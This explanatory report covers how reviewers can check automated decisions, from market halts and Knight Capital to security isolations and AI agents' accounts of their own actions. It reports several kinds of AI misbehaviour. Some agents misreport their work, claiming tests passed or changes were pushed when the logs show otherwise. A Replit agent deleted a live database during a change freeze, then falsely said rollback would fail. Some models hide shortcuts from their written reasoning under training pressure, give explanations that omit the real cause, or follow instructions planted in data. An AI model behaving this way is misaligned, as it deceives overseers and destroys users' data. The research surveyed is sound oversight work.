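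In responses that the SEC published, market participants explained how the pauses may also have prolonged the disorder. The bands were twice as wide at the opening as later, so fund prices could fall in large steps but had to climb back in smaller ones. Some funds also paused again right after reopening, because five minutes was too short for the shares they held to settle.

The market-wide circuit breaker, by contrast, did not trigger. Its lowest threshold is a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500, and the published index fell only 5.2 per cent. But the index used prices from each share's home exchange, and for New York shares that had not yet opened, it used Friday's closing price. At live prices, the shares held by the largest S&P 500 fund were down 8 per cent. If the index had used live prices, it would probably have crossed the threshold, and all US share trading would have stopped for 15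 minutes.

This is the awning problem from the first section in reverse, because the software applied the rule correctly to a fall that looked smaller than it was. A log entry reading "index down 5.2 per cent, no halt" would be accurate but would mislead anyone who did not check how old the prices were. It is also unclear whether a halt would have helped, given how badly the individual pauses worked.

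ICI, the fund industry's trade body, blamed the way trading reopened. Its *Traders, Start Your Engines* argues that the rules for halting trading worked, but that each exchange restarted it differently. ICI had an interest in steering blame away from the design of its members' funds, although the complaints about funds pausing again support its point. Markets Media reports that the SEC later adopted Amendment 12, which sets common guidelines for reopening. As on Qantas flight 72, people could fix a rule that had worked badly without agreeing on what set off the day's events.

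### Halts in 2025 and 2026

On 6 November 2026 the Korean exchange halted trading for 20 minutes from 9:03 am because the KOSPI share index had fallen more than 8 per cent from the previous close. At 9:25, two minutes after the halt was due to end, the Korea Times published *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), which already linked the fall to worries that the US midterm election results would slow the building of AI data centres.

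The exchange explained the halt with a number that anyone can check. The explanation for the fall may well be right, but nobody could have tested it in 22 minutes. US regulators took almost five months to answer a comparable question in 2010. The halt was also the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year. The 8 per cent rule applies whatever the reason for the selling, so it cannot help explain how one day's fall differed from another's.

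Some halts are not protective actions. On 28 November 2025, trading stopped on CME's electronic futures and options markets, and investingLive's *Ongoing issues have halted trade at the CME for an extended time* (2025) quotes the exchange's statement that the cause was a cooling problem at a data centre. In a price record, the outage looks much like a long circuit breaker. Reviewers studying how markets behave around protective halts would need the exchange's statement to know that they should exclude it.

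Exchanges and traders may also disagree about which side should adapt. After turmoil in India's closing auction, which sets the day's final share prices, the head of the country's National Stock Exchange blamed trading algorithms. Lai (2026), in *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*, reports his view that traders should retrain their algorithms instead of asking the regulator to change the auction. He speaks for the exchange that runs the auction, and who should have to adapt is a judgement that even a complete record of the orders could not settle.

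### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost control of the software that sent its orders to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reconstructs the failure step by step:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.
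3. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server. Power Peg started, and without its counter it kept buying and selling.

The software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

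Staff saw almost at once that something was wrong but could not tell what. The unwanted shares piled up in an account that also held positions from other sources, and the monitoring screen could not keep up with the number of trades. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had set them up as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Then the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

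The fault was on the one server without the new code. Removing that code was a natural mistake, because it was the obvious recent change and undoing the latest change is often sensible. Counting each server's outgoing orders would have identified the faulty one in seconds. The technicians were also looking for the cause while the software was still trading. They could have disconnected it from the market without knowing the cause, but Knight had no written procedure for when to do so.

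The later reconstruction is much firmer than any account of the flash crash, although Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The cause was in one firm's unchanging code, so an engineer could in principle restore the counter, run the code again and see it stop. The effects on other people are less exact, because nobody can say precisely what prices would have been without Knight's trades. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10 per cent.

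### Reviewing an automatic isolation

Suppose security software cuts an accountant's computer off the company network at 2:02 pm. An analyst opens the case twenty minutes later and has to decide whether the software was right and whether to reconnect the machine.

The analyst starts with the events that triggered the alerts, because an alert's title already contains a conclusion. For example, a program might trigger a "Credential theft" alert by reading a protected part of memory, which some legitimate backup tools also do.

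Several alerts may come from one event. In the QNET case, two detectors fired within the same second, possibly in response to the same command. If so, the second alert adds little evidence to the first. The analyst also needs to know which version of each detector was running, since a later version may score the same events differently.

Next, the analyst checks what the isolation actually blocked and when. A command sent at 2:02 may not have reached the machine until 2:04, and that delay matters if data left the network in between.

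To check whether an intrusion was real, the analyst looks first for records that the computer could not change, such as sign-in records on another server, network traffic logs and copies of incoming email, because anyone who controlled the computer could have edited its logs. If the network equipment recorded a connection at 1:55 that is missing from the computer's own log, somebody may have removed the entry, although the logging may also have failed.

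After finding a harmless cause or removing the intruder, the analyst reconnects the machine and watches it for a while. If the analyst can do neither, someone has to decide how much risk to accept.

An automatic isolation may have responded to a real attack even if analysts later find no independent evidence of one. Suppose a company has 500 automatic isolations a year and 99 per cent of them respond to real attacks, as Microsoft says of its detectors. That makes 495 real attacks and 5 false alarms. If analysts find independent evidence in 80 per cent of the real attacks, they find none in the other 99, and none in the 5 false alarms. An isolation for which they find no evidence therefore still has a 95 per cent chance (99 out of 104) of having responded to a real attack.

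If only half of the isolations on this company's network respond to real attacks, there would be 50 real attacks without evidence and 250 false alarms, so the chance that an attack was real after an empty search falls to 17 per cent. An analyst who does not know the local rate cannot interpret an empty search. The rate is hard to measure because people calculate it from the verdicts in earlier reviews. If analysts have closed every empty search as a false alarm, their figures will make the software look worse than it is.

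Some mistaken actions are easy to confirm. In April 2010 a faulty update caused McAfee's antivirus software to treat an essential Windows file as malicious and remove it from use. Computers running Windows XP lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly, and hospitals in Rhode Island postponed non-urgent operations. Engineers could reproduce the fault by putting the same file and update on a clean computer, since neither behaves differently when tested. An attack is harder to reproduce, because an intruder who has noticed that a computer was isolated will not repeat the attack.

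### Incident accounts written by language models

A security team with hundreds of such cases may have a language model write the first account of each. These accounts mix statements that need different checks. "The laptop contacted this address at 1:55" can be checked against the traffic log. "The attacker was after payroll data" is a guess about intent. "No other machine was affected" is reliable only to the extent that the logs cover the other machines, and it is the statement most likely to lead investigators to stop early.

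An overall accuracy score can therefore mislead. If 19 of the 20 statements in an account are correct, it scores 95 per cent, but the incorrect statement may be the only reason given for isolating the machine. Reviewers should find the statement the action depended on and check it first.

A model can also identify an attack correctly but cut off a machine that wasn't involved, as the models in Barnes's *OpenSec* tests often did. Barnes tested the models' actions, not their written explanations, but a reviewer who reads a correct description of the attacker could easily assume that everything the model shut down was part of the attack. An explanation should therefore give separate evidence for each machine or user account that the software cut off.

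A model's agreement with the detectors is also weak evidence if its input included their alerts. A model shown an alert titled "credential theft" may explain how credential theft took place, and readers may then mistake one source for two. Its conclusion would be more independent if it were given only the underlying events, without the alert titles.

Even the underlying events may contain text that the intruder wrote, such as a file name or an email. In Barnes's tests, planted instructions sometimes changed what the models did, so they can probably also change the account a model writes. Reviewers should therefore trace each important statement to a record that the intruder could not have written.

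## Asking a language model why it made a decision

Reviewers can check an incident account's claims about the network against traffic logs and sign-in records, but no outside log records why the model chose an action. The easiest way to get a reason is to ask the model. An analyst who finds that an agent has isolated a server can type "Why did you do that?" and read a fluent reply within seconds. To judge that reply, the analyst needs to know how the model produced it.

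### What happens when someone asks "why?"

A language model writes in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe this as applying one function M again and again. If Sₖ is all the text so far, the next step is

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means adding the new token at the end. Only the text carries over from one step to the next. Software usually stores some internal values to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the text. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word.

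When someone later asks a language model why it acted, the model repeats the same process on a longer text, which now includes the action, the question and anything that happened in between. Suppose an agent isolates a server at 2:02 because its name resembles one on a list of infected machines. At 2:20 a scan finds malware on the server, and the result is added to the transcript. If an analyst asks why at 2:30, the most natural reply is that the server was infected, which the agent could not have known at 2:02.

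The new computation is still partly connected to the old one. When the same model reads the same text, it rebuilds the same internal values for everything before the decision, so its reply could in principle draw on whatever drove the decision, but it doesn't have to. The connection is weaker if the developer has since updated the model, or if the surrounding software has shortened the transcript or dropped the camera images.

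A model's stated reasoning is better evidence of why it acted than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the model writes the reasoning before acting and every later token depends on it. The reasoning can still be incomplete. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs the earlier numbers to compute the next one, but a reader cannot tell from the numbers which formula it used.

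Writing out reasoning also takes time. A model with about a second to act may have to issue its command without writing any, and its own explanation of the decision would then consist only of its answer to a question asked later.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

Researchers can tell whether an explanation omits the real cause only if they know that cause, and the simplest way to know it is to plant it themselves. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues did this by adding biases to prompts, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then favoured (A) on new questions and gave convincing reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Those models are long obsolete, but later researchers have used the same design.

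A second approach is to look inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path estimates the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the low or middle nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

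Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. The same could happen with other decisions. An agent trained on thousands of incident reports can write the kind of justification analysts give for isolating a machine, regardless of what led to its own choice.

The researchers also gave Claude a harder problem, the cosine of a large number. When they included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to it. Without a hint, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. Finding no trace is weaker evidence than finding a different method, because the tools captured only a fraction of the model's computation. The analysis also took a few hours of human work for a prompt of a few dozen words,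 so it is not yet a routine way to check an explanation.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (April 2025) describes a larger test of planted hints, this time on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues added a hint about the answer to a question and looked for cases in which the model changed its answer to match. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated reasoning mentioned using the hint only one time in four on average, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

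With a rate that low, a reviewer learns little when an explanation doesn't mention a cue. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a cue influenced a decision, and that the model mentions such cues a quarter of the time when they matter and never otherwise. If the explanation doesn't mention the cue, the chance that it mattered falls only to 43 per cent (0.375 out of 0.875). A mention would be much more informative, although a real model may also mention cues that had no effect.

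Tests with planted hints work only when the hints influence the model's answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hints influence newer models less and less, which leaves researchers few cases to study. A model that ignores every planted hint could still give false reasons for its other decisions.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

A model's answer may already be determined before it writes out its reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five small open models with four kinds of two-choice question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded each model's internal values at the last token before the reasoning began. Using 500 training questions, they averaged these values separately for the questions the model went on to answer "yes" and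 those it answered "no", then used the difference between the two averages to predict its answers to 500 new questions.

The method's score is how often it would rank a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On two of the tasks, spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, it scored above 0.98 for every model. On logical deduction it scored only 0.69 to 0.88. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised the accuracy of the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65 to 90 per cent. The models therefore seem to settle easy questions before writing out their reasoning and work out harder ones partly in the text.

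An answer may be predictable because the question makes it likely, rather than because the model has already chosen it. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the model's internal values towards the opposite answer while it wrote. This changed the answer more often than an equally strong push in a random direction. In one example, the model had correctly answered a question about the footballer Lionel Messi. Under the push, it wrote that he was a basketball player and gave the wrong answer to match. In other cases, it wrote true statements and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

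The researchers kept applying the push while the model wrote, so some of its effect may have come through the altered text. They also found that the text has some influence of its own. Removing the reasoning changed at most 20 per cent of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, but when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task.

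Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied actions instead of answers. Their agent, which ran on the open model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze. The researchers cut its reasoning short at many points and made it choose a direction each time. Over 1,276 decisions, its preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the reasoning contained an identifiable statement of the choice, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens earlier.

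The reasoning still affected the model's choice in this experiment. The model's preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled, and when Okcu and colleagues gave the model the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision, its choice followed that text. Reasons the model writes after its preference has settled are the most open to doubt, but a reader cannot tell which ones those are.

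Okcu and colleagues describe three failures in which the agent walked into a wall even though the model, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked. A reviewer who asked this agent what it knew would get a true answer, but might wrongly conclude that it had used that knowledge.

### Reports that change with the wording

An agent's account of how a task is going can change even when the task has not. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the models had to rate their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They also had a tool that was described as clearing internal strain and returning them to a neutral state, but it only returned a message.

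After the models used the tool, their strain ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, even though every submission still failed. A plainly described status check lowered the ratings less in every model, by 0 to 0.57 points. The tool's description mattered more than its reply. When Szeider kept the description but made the reply neutral, the ratings still fell by 1.29 points.

Szeider then told the models to rate only their progress and to ignore soothing language. Ratings from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still fell. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

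These ratings may be accurate. Szeider points out that a patient who takes a sugar pill may really feel less pain, and the description could likewise have changed something inside the model that the rating correctly reflected. But either way, the ratings mislead a reviewer who wants to know how the task was going.

The experiment tested models' reports of a state and did not ask for their reasons, but reviewers can still use its method. They can add an irrelevant but suggestive line, such as "calibration complete", to a copy of the transcript and ask the agent again how confident it was in its action. If the stated confidence rises, it is poor evidence about the action. If it stays the same, the report has passed one test but may still be unfaithful.

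### Self-explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for self-explanations. They start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model judges that a 45-year-old patient does not have heart disease and gives the patient's age as the main reason. A reader would expect a different answer for an otherwise identical 65-year-old. If the model had given normal cholesterol as the reason, the reader would expect the same answer for both patients.

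The test had four steps:

1. A model answered a question and explained its answer.
2. The researchers chose a second case from the same data that differed in one or two details.
3. Another model, the predictor, guessed how the first model would answer the second case, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.
4. The first model answered the second case, which showed whether each guess was right.

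Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 such pairs. The questions covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five different models acted as predictors. The second cases came from the existing data, so they were mostly realistic. Methods that insert random words or edit one fact at a time can produce medically implausible patients.

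The score is the *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right in 140 of 200 cases without the explanations (0.70) and in 158 with them (0.79). The NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 18 of the predictor's 60 mistakes. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction with the explanations, and 0 would mean that they didn't change the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor were right in only 131 cases with the explanations, the score would be −0.15, which would mean that they caused more mistakes than they prevented.

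All 18 models had positive scores, from 11 to 37 per cent. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The explanations were therefore informative, but the predictors still made most of the mistakes they would have made without them.

Results varied more by subject than by model. The average score was 43 per cent for diabetes and 6 per cent for moral dilemmas. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the closed models showed no clear trend. Reviewers therefore cannot assume that the most capable model explains itself best.

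Some of the shortfall comes from randomness in the models' answers rather than from the explanations, because a model that answers the same question differently on different tries cannot be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible score for two models by asking them the same questions many times. Qwen3-32B scored 36 per cent against an estimated maximum of 78 per cent, and Gemma 3 27B scored 35 per cent against 91 per cent. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall in both models.

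### When the stated principle fails

The study also counted highly misleading explanations, defined as those after which all five predictors guessed wrong. These made up about 6 to 9 per cent of explanations from recent commercial models and up to 15 per cent of those from the smallest open models.

In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. Under that principle, the car should go straight whoever is in the road. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

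The explanation for the first choice is reasonable, and its wording gives no sign of a problem. The sex of the victims probably mattered, but this is apparent only from the second case. Each model answered each version only once, so one reversal could be chance. Repeating both versions many times would show whether it was.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble putting into words how they use the facts that matter to a task. Apart from the dilemma, their data does not support the idea that models mainly hide socially awkward reasons. When models predicted people's incomes, explanations were more likely to mislead if the second case changed the person's education or occupation, while changing sex, race or age made no difference. In the breast cancer cases, the problem arose with radiation therapy. A reviewer should therefore check the ordinary technical reasons in an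 explanation as carefully as the sensitive ones.

### How much of this is self-knowledge

A sensible account of a heart disease case could help a predictor even if it came from someone else. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average scores for the top three models in each family:

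| Model family | Score with the model's own explanation | Score with another model's explanation | Outsider's score as a share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

In every family, models explained themselves better than outsiders explained them, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack. Part of the advantage could come from a model rereading its own stated reasoning. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

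In the last column, a model that knew only the question and the answer provided around nine tenths of the benefit. This suggests that these explanations were useful mostly because they drew on general knowledge of which facts matter in such cases. Self-knowledge added only 1.7 to 4.3 points.

The comparison follows earlier introspection experiments by Felix Binder and colleagues, who argued in *Looking Inward* (2025) that a model with self-knowledge should predict its own behaviour better than another model can, even a stronger one. They found that models can learn to do this. Their experiments show that self-knowledge is possible, but a reviewer needs to know whether the model used any to explain a particular decision.

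### When training discourages a model from mentioning shortcuts

Training can make a model's stated reasoning less informative without improving its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that Google analysed to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a high score without solving the problem, became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 per cent, so the reasoning alone could have misled a reader into thinking that the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run in which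 the reasoning was hidden from the grading, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

If the 26 per cent rise reflects real shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Reviewers who relied on the stated reasoning would have missed about four times as many.

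OpenAI had seen a similar pattern in 2025. Naru News reports that when OpenAI penalised a model's reasoning, the model cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer wrote about cheating. Developers then lose a useful way to detect it. In the same research, a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 per cent of cases in which a model ended a test early so that it appeared to pass, while a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95 per cent.

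Before relying on a model's reasons, a reviewer should ask its developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised the model for the reasons it gave. A model that never mentions guessing may have learned not to guess, or it may still guess and have learned not to write about it.

### Evidence or mere text

Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations are imperfect but should not be discarded. Levy and colleagues think stated reasoning is material the model uses for its next step and should not be read as an explanation. Both views have good experiments supporting them, partly because Mayne and colleagues want an explanation to predict behaviour, while Levy and colleagues want it to describe the computation.

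An explanation can help people predict a model's behavior without describing how the model works, as the addition example shows. "I carried the 1" is a false account of how Claude added 36 and 59, but anyone who believed it would correctly predict the model's answers to most similar sums. A predictive explanation may be enough for a reviewer who wants to know whether an agent will isolate the wrong server again. But an engineer who has to repair the agent needs to know the mechanism, and a false account could lead them to waste weeks looking for a step that does not exist.

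Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a related argument about language models that explain human choices. Predicting a choice and giving a plausible reason for it does not prove that a model has explained it, because a system could predict well and then attach a persuasive story to each prediction. Wang therefore asks whether a system that only rationalizes could have passed the same test.

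By that standard, the gain of 11 to 37 per cent is weak evidence of self-knowledge, since outsiders' explanations achieved most of it. The remaining few points are better evidence because outsiders with the same question and answer could not produce them. Wang also notes that people can give convincing reasons for choices that experimenters have secretly altered. An operator's account of a decision therefore needs checking too, and a model's errors do not by themselves make its account worthless.

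The evidence supports using a self-explanation as a lead, but it is too weak to establish the cause of a single event, because the positive results are averages over thousands of cases and a reviewer usually has only one. In the worked example above, a predictor who had read the explanations still got 42 of 200 cases wrong. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also studied models with no obvious incentive to mislead, whereas an agent under investigation may have learned in training that some answers score higher.

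Reviewers are more likely to get an accurate explanation if they use the same version of the model and give it a transcript that ends at the action, so that later findings and the outcome cannot shape the reply. They can also put the question to several fresh copies in different words, and ask what change in the situation would have led to a different action. Engineers can test an answer such as "I would have left the server alone if the login had come from inside the company" by changing that condition in a rerun, but they can predict almost nothing from "I isolated the server because it posed a threat." If the copies disagree about the condition, at least some of the answers are wrong.

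It can also help to compare an agent's report with its logs, train models to disclose their mistakes, or read their internal states, but asking the model is usually the easiest first step.

### How far these tests are from split-second decisions

None of these experiments involved a system that had to act within a second. Mayne and colleagues had models sort written descriptions of patients and employees into two groups. Whether the explanation came before or after the answer varied at random, so their results do not isolate explanations given afterwards.

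Okcu and colleagues' maze agent chose real actions, but it had plenty of time. It typically generated 523 tokens between when its preference settled and when it stated its choice in writing. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, that would take more than five seconds, while the car in the earlier braking example had 1.1 seconds in total.

The small models that Cox and colleagues studied may be closer to fast control, because they often settled on answers to easy questions before writing anything. If a model that must act at once decides in the same way, it will later have to explain a choice it made without written reasoning. The addition study is the closest example of how such an explanation could go wrong. Claude found the sum without written steps, then described a method it had not used. But arithmetic has a standard textbook method that a model can recite, and nobody has shown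 whether explanations of emergency actions are wrong as often.

In some fast systems, such as SENTINEL-RL, the language model that explains an action did not choose it. Like the outside models in Mayne and colleagues' comparison, it has no self-knowledge about the decision. Those outside models did nearly as well as the models they replaced, but they were explaining other language models, which had learned from similar text and may weigh a patient's age or cholesterol in much the same way. A braking controller that works from laser points shares no such background with the language model that explains it. A driving language model does explain a path it planned itself, but its text may have played no part in choosing that path.

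## Comparing a system's account with what it did

When an analyst asks an agent about a server it isolated, the reply often combines a *self-report*, the system's own account of what it did ("I isolated server 14 at 2:02"), with a self-explanation, its account of why ("because it was infected"). The analyst can check the self-report in minutes by looking for the isolation command in a log that the agent did not write. This check is worth making first, because an agent that gets its own actions wrong is a poor source for its reasons.

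Most of the evidence on such checks comes from coding agents, which edit and run software for developers. They have far more time to act than a braking car, but people review them in a similar way. A developer hands over a task, does something else, and later reads a message about what the agent did.

### What coding agents leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. They compared the plan the agent stated, the tool calls that the surrounding software logged, and the agent's final message to the developer. Their first measure is *omission*:

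omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report refers to) / (all logged actions)

If an agent made 50 tool calls and mentioned 5 of them, its omission would be 0.9. The average was 0.906, so the reports mentioned about one action in eleven.

This figure overstates the problem because the method matches each claim to at most one action. A sentence such as "I updated the twelve handlers" counts as one claim, so it can cover only one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so even a flawless report of that length could cover only 7 per cent of the actions in such a session.

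The second measure, *recoverability*, is how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report alone. A language model given only the report listed the kinds of action it implied, such as reading files, writing files or running commands. The researchers scored this list against the log with F1, which falls if the list contains wrong actions or omits real ones. The average score was 0.20, where 1 is perfect. Brevity explains much of this too, since a correct list of four actions from a log of 59 would score only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13.

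More worryingly, the reports were about equally thin whether or not the work had gone well. Reports on code that developers later changed or removed had omitted only 1.6 percentage points more. A reviewer therefore can't judge how well the work went by how much the report includes.

A report can also be true and still leave out an important action, such as resetting an innocent user's account. To find such omissions, the reviewer has to look for each log entry in the report, as well as check each claim in the report against the log.

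### Reports that drift towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe what the agent had planned instead of what it did. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of action types and calculated

drift = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

Here |R| is the number of actions in the report, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run a test, but skip the test. If it reports all three steps, the report matches the plan on all three and the log on two of the three, so the drift is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. If it reports only the two steps it took, the drift is zero.

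Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports were typically closer to the log when agents had followed their plans exactly, and tended to resemble the abandoned plan in the sessions that departed furthest.

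The measure is coarse, because a typical report contains only four claims. Some of the correlation may also be a mathematical artifact, since a log that lacks the planned kinds of action will often lack the reported kinds too, whatever the agent writes. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the result, but doesn't fully rule this out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not treat drift as evidence of intent.

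A system's plan is weak evidence that its report is accurate. Even if both mention running the tests, the reviewer still has to find the test run in the log.

### Claims that the log does not support

In two of these sessions, the agent reported a step that would normally have come next but that the log did not show. In one, it reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed only searches through the test files. In the other, it reported sending its changes to the shared repository, but the log ended with a status check.

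An agent's claim can be true even if the log has no entry for it. One agent reported modifying 39 files when the log showed only a few edits, but a script may have changed the rest. A reviewer would have to compare the files from before and after the run to check.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how often claims were unsupported, but this was the measure that failed. They had a language model compare claims with the log, then coded 99 of the claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model accepted 66 of these claims and the researchers accepted 36. They agreed on 55, compared with about 45 expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model rated 35.3 per cent of claims across the whole study as unsupported, but the researchers draw no conclusion from this figure.

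Here the language model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that had been rejected in the hand coding. This failure is useful to know about because a company with thousands of agent reports might well use a language model to check them. Ordinary software can do some of these checks more reliably, for example by searching the log for the exact file or command that a claim names.

In a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes. In 22.58 per cent of them, about 3,600, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. The study is not independent of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's, because 5,785 of its sessions come from the collection they used.

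The 22.58 per cent is a share of the problems developers noticed, not of all reports, so it excludes false reports that nobody questioned. The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while problems of all kinds became less frequent. But the growth was not statistically significant for code editors or command-line tools separately, so some of it may come from a shift towards command-line tools, where misreporting made up a larger share of problems.

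Tang and colleagues also tried to work out the cause of each episode from the conversation. For misreporting, they labeled nearly half of the causes "cannot determine". They could tell from the record that a statement was false, but often not why the system had made it.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him that rolling back to an earlier version would not restore the data.

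| Statement by the agent | Other evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted data from the live database | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it | True |
| A rollback would not work | Lemkin recovered the data; Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, said that rollback covers database changes | False |
| It panicked | None | Unknown |

The false statement about rollbacks could have done the most lasting damage, because a user who believed it might have given up on the data. The agent may have lacked good information rather than lied. According to TechTarget, Masad said it didn't have access to the proper internal documents.

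The confession of panic is the most memorable part of the account and the hardest to use, because a command log can show that queries returned nothing and that a deletion followed, but not that panic led from one to the other. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a similar case from November 2026, in which Claude deleted a year of William Baude's lecture notes and apologized, blaming its "own carelessness". Baude could confirm that the files were gone, and he recovered them from Dropbox, but "carelessness" is just as hard to check as panic because it gives an engineer nothing specific to look for.

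Agreement between an account and an independent record therefore proves what the system did, but not why it did it.

### Training a model to report its own violations

Developers can also try to make the account itself more honest. An ordinary final message has to be helpful, well written and convincing as well as true, and training that rewards all of these together may reward a confident false claim. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate honesty from the rest:

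1. The model answers a request, and training rewards the answer in the usual way.
2. A new instruction asks the model for a *confession*. The model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty.
4. The confession's score never affects the reward for the answer.

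A model that cheats can therefore keep its reward for cheating and earn a second reward for admitting it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

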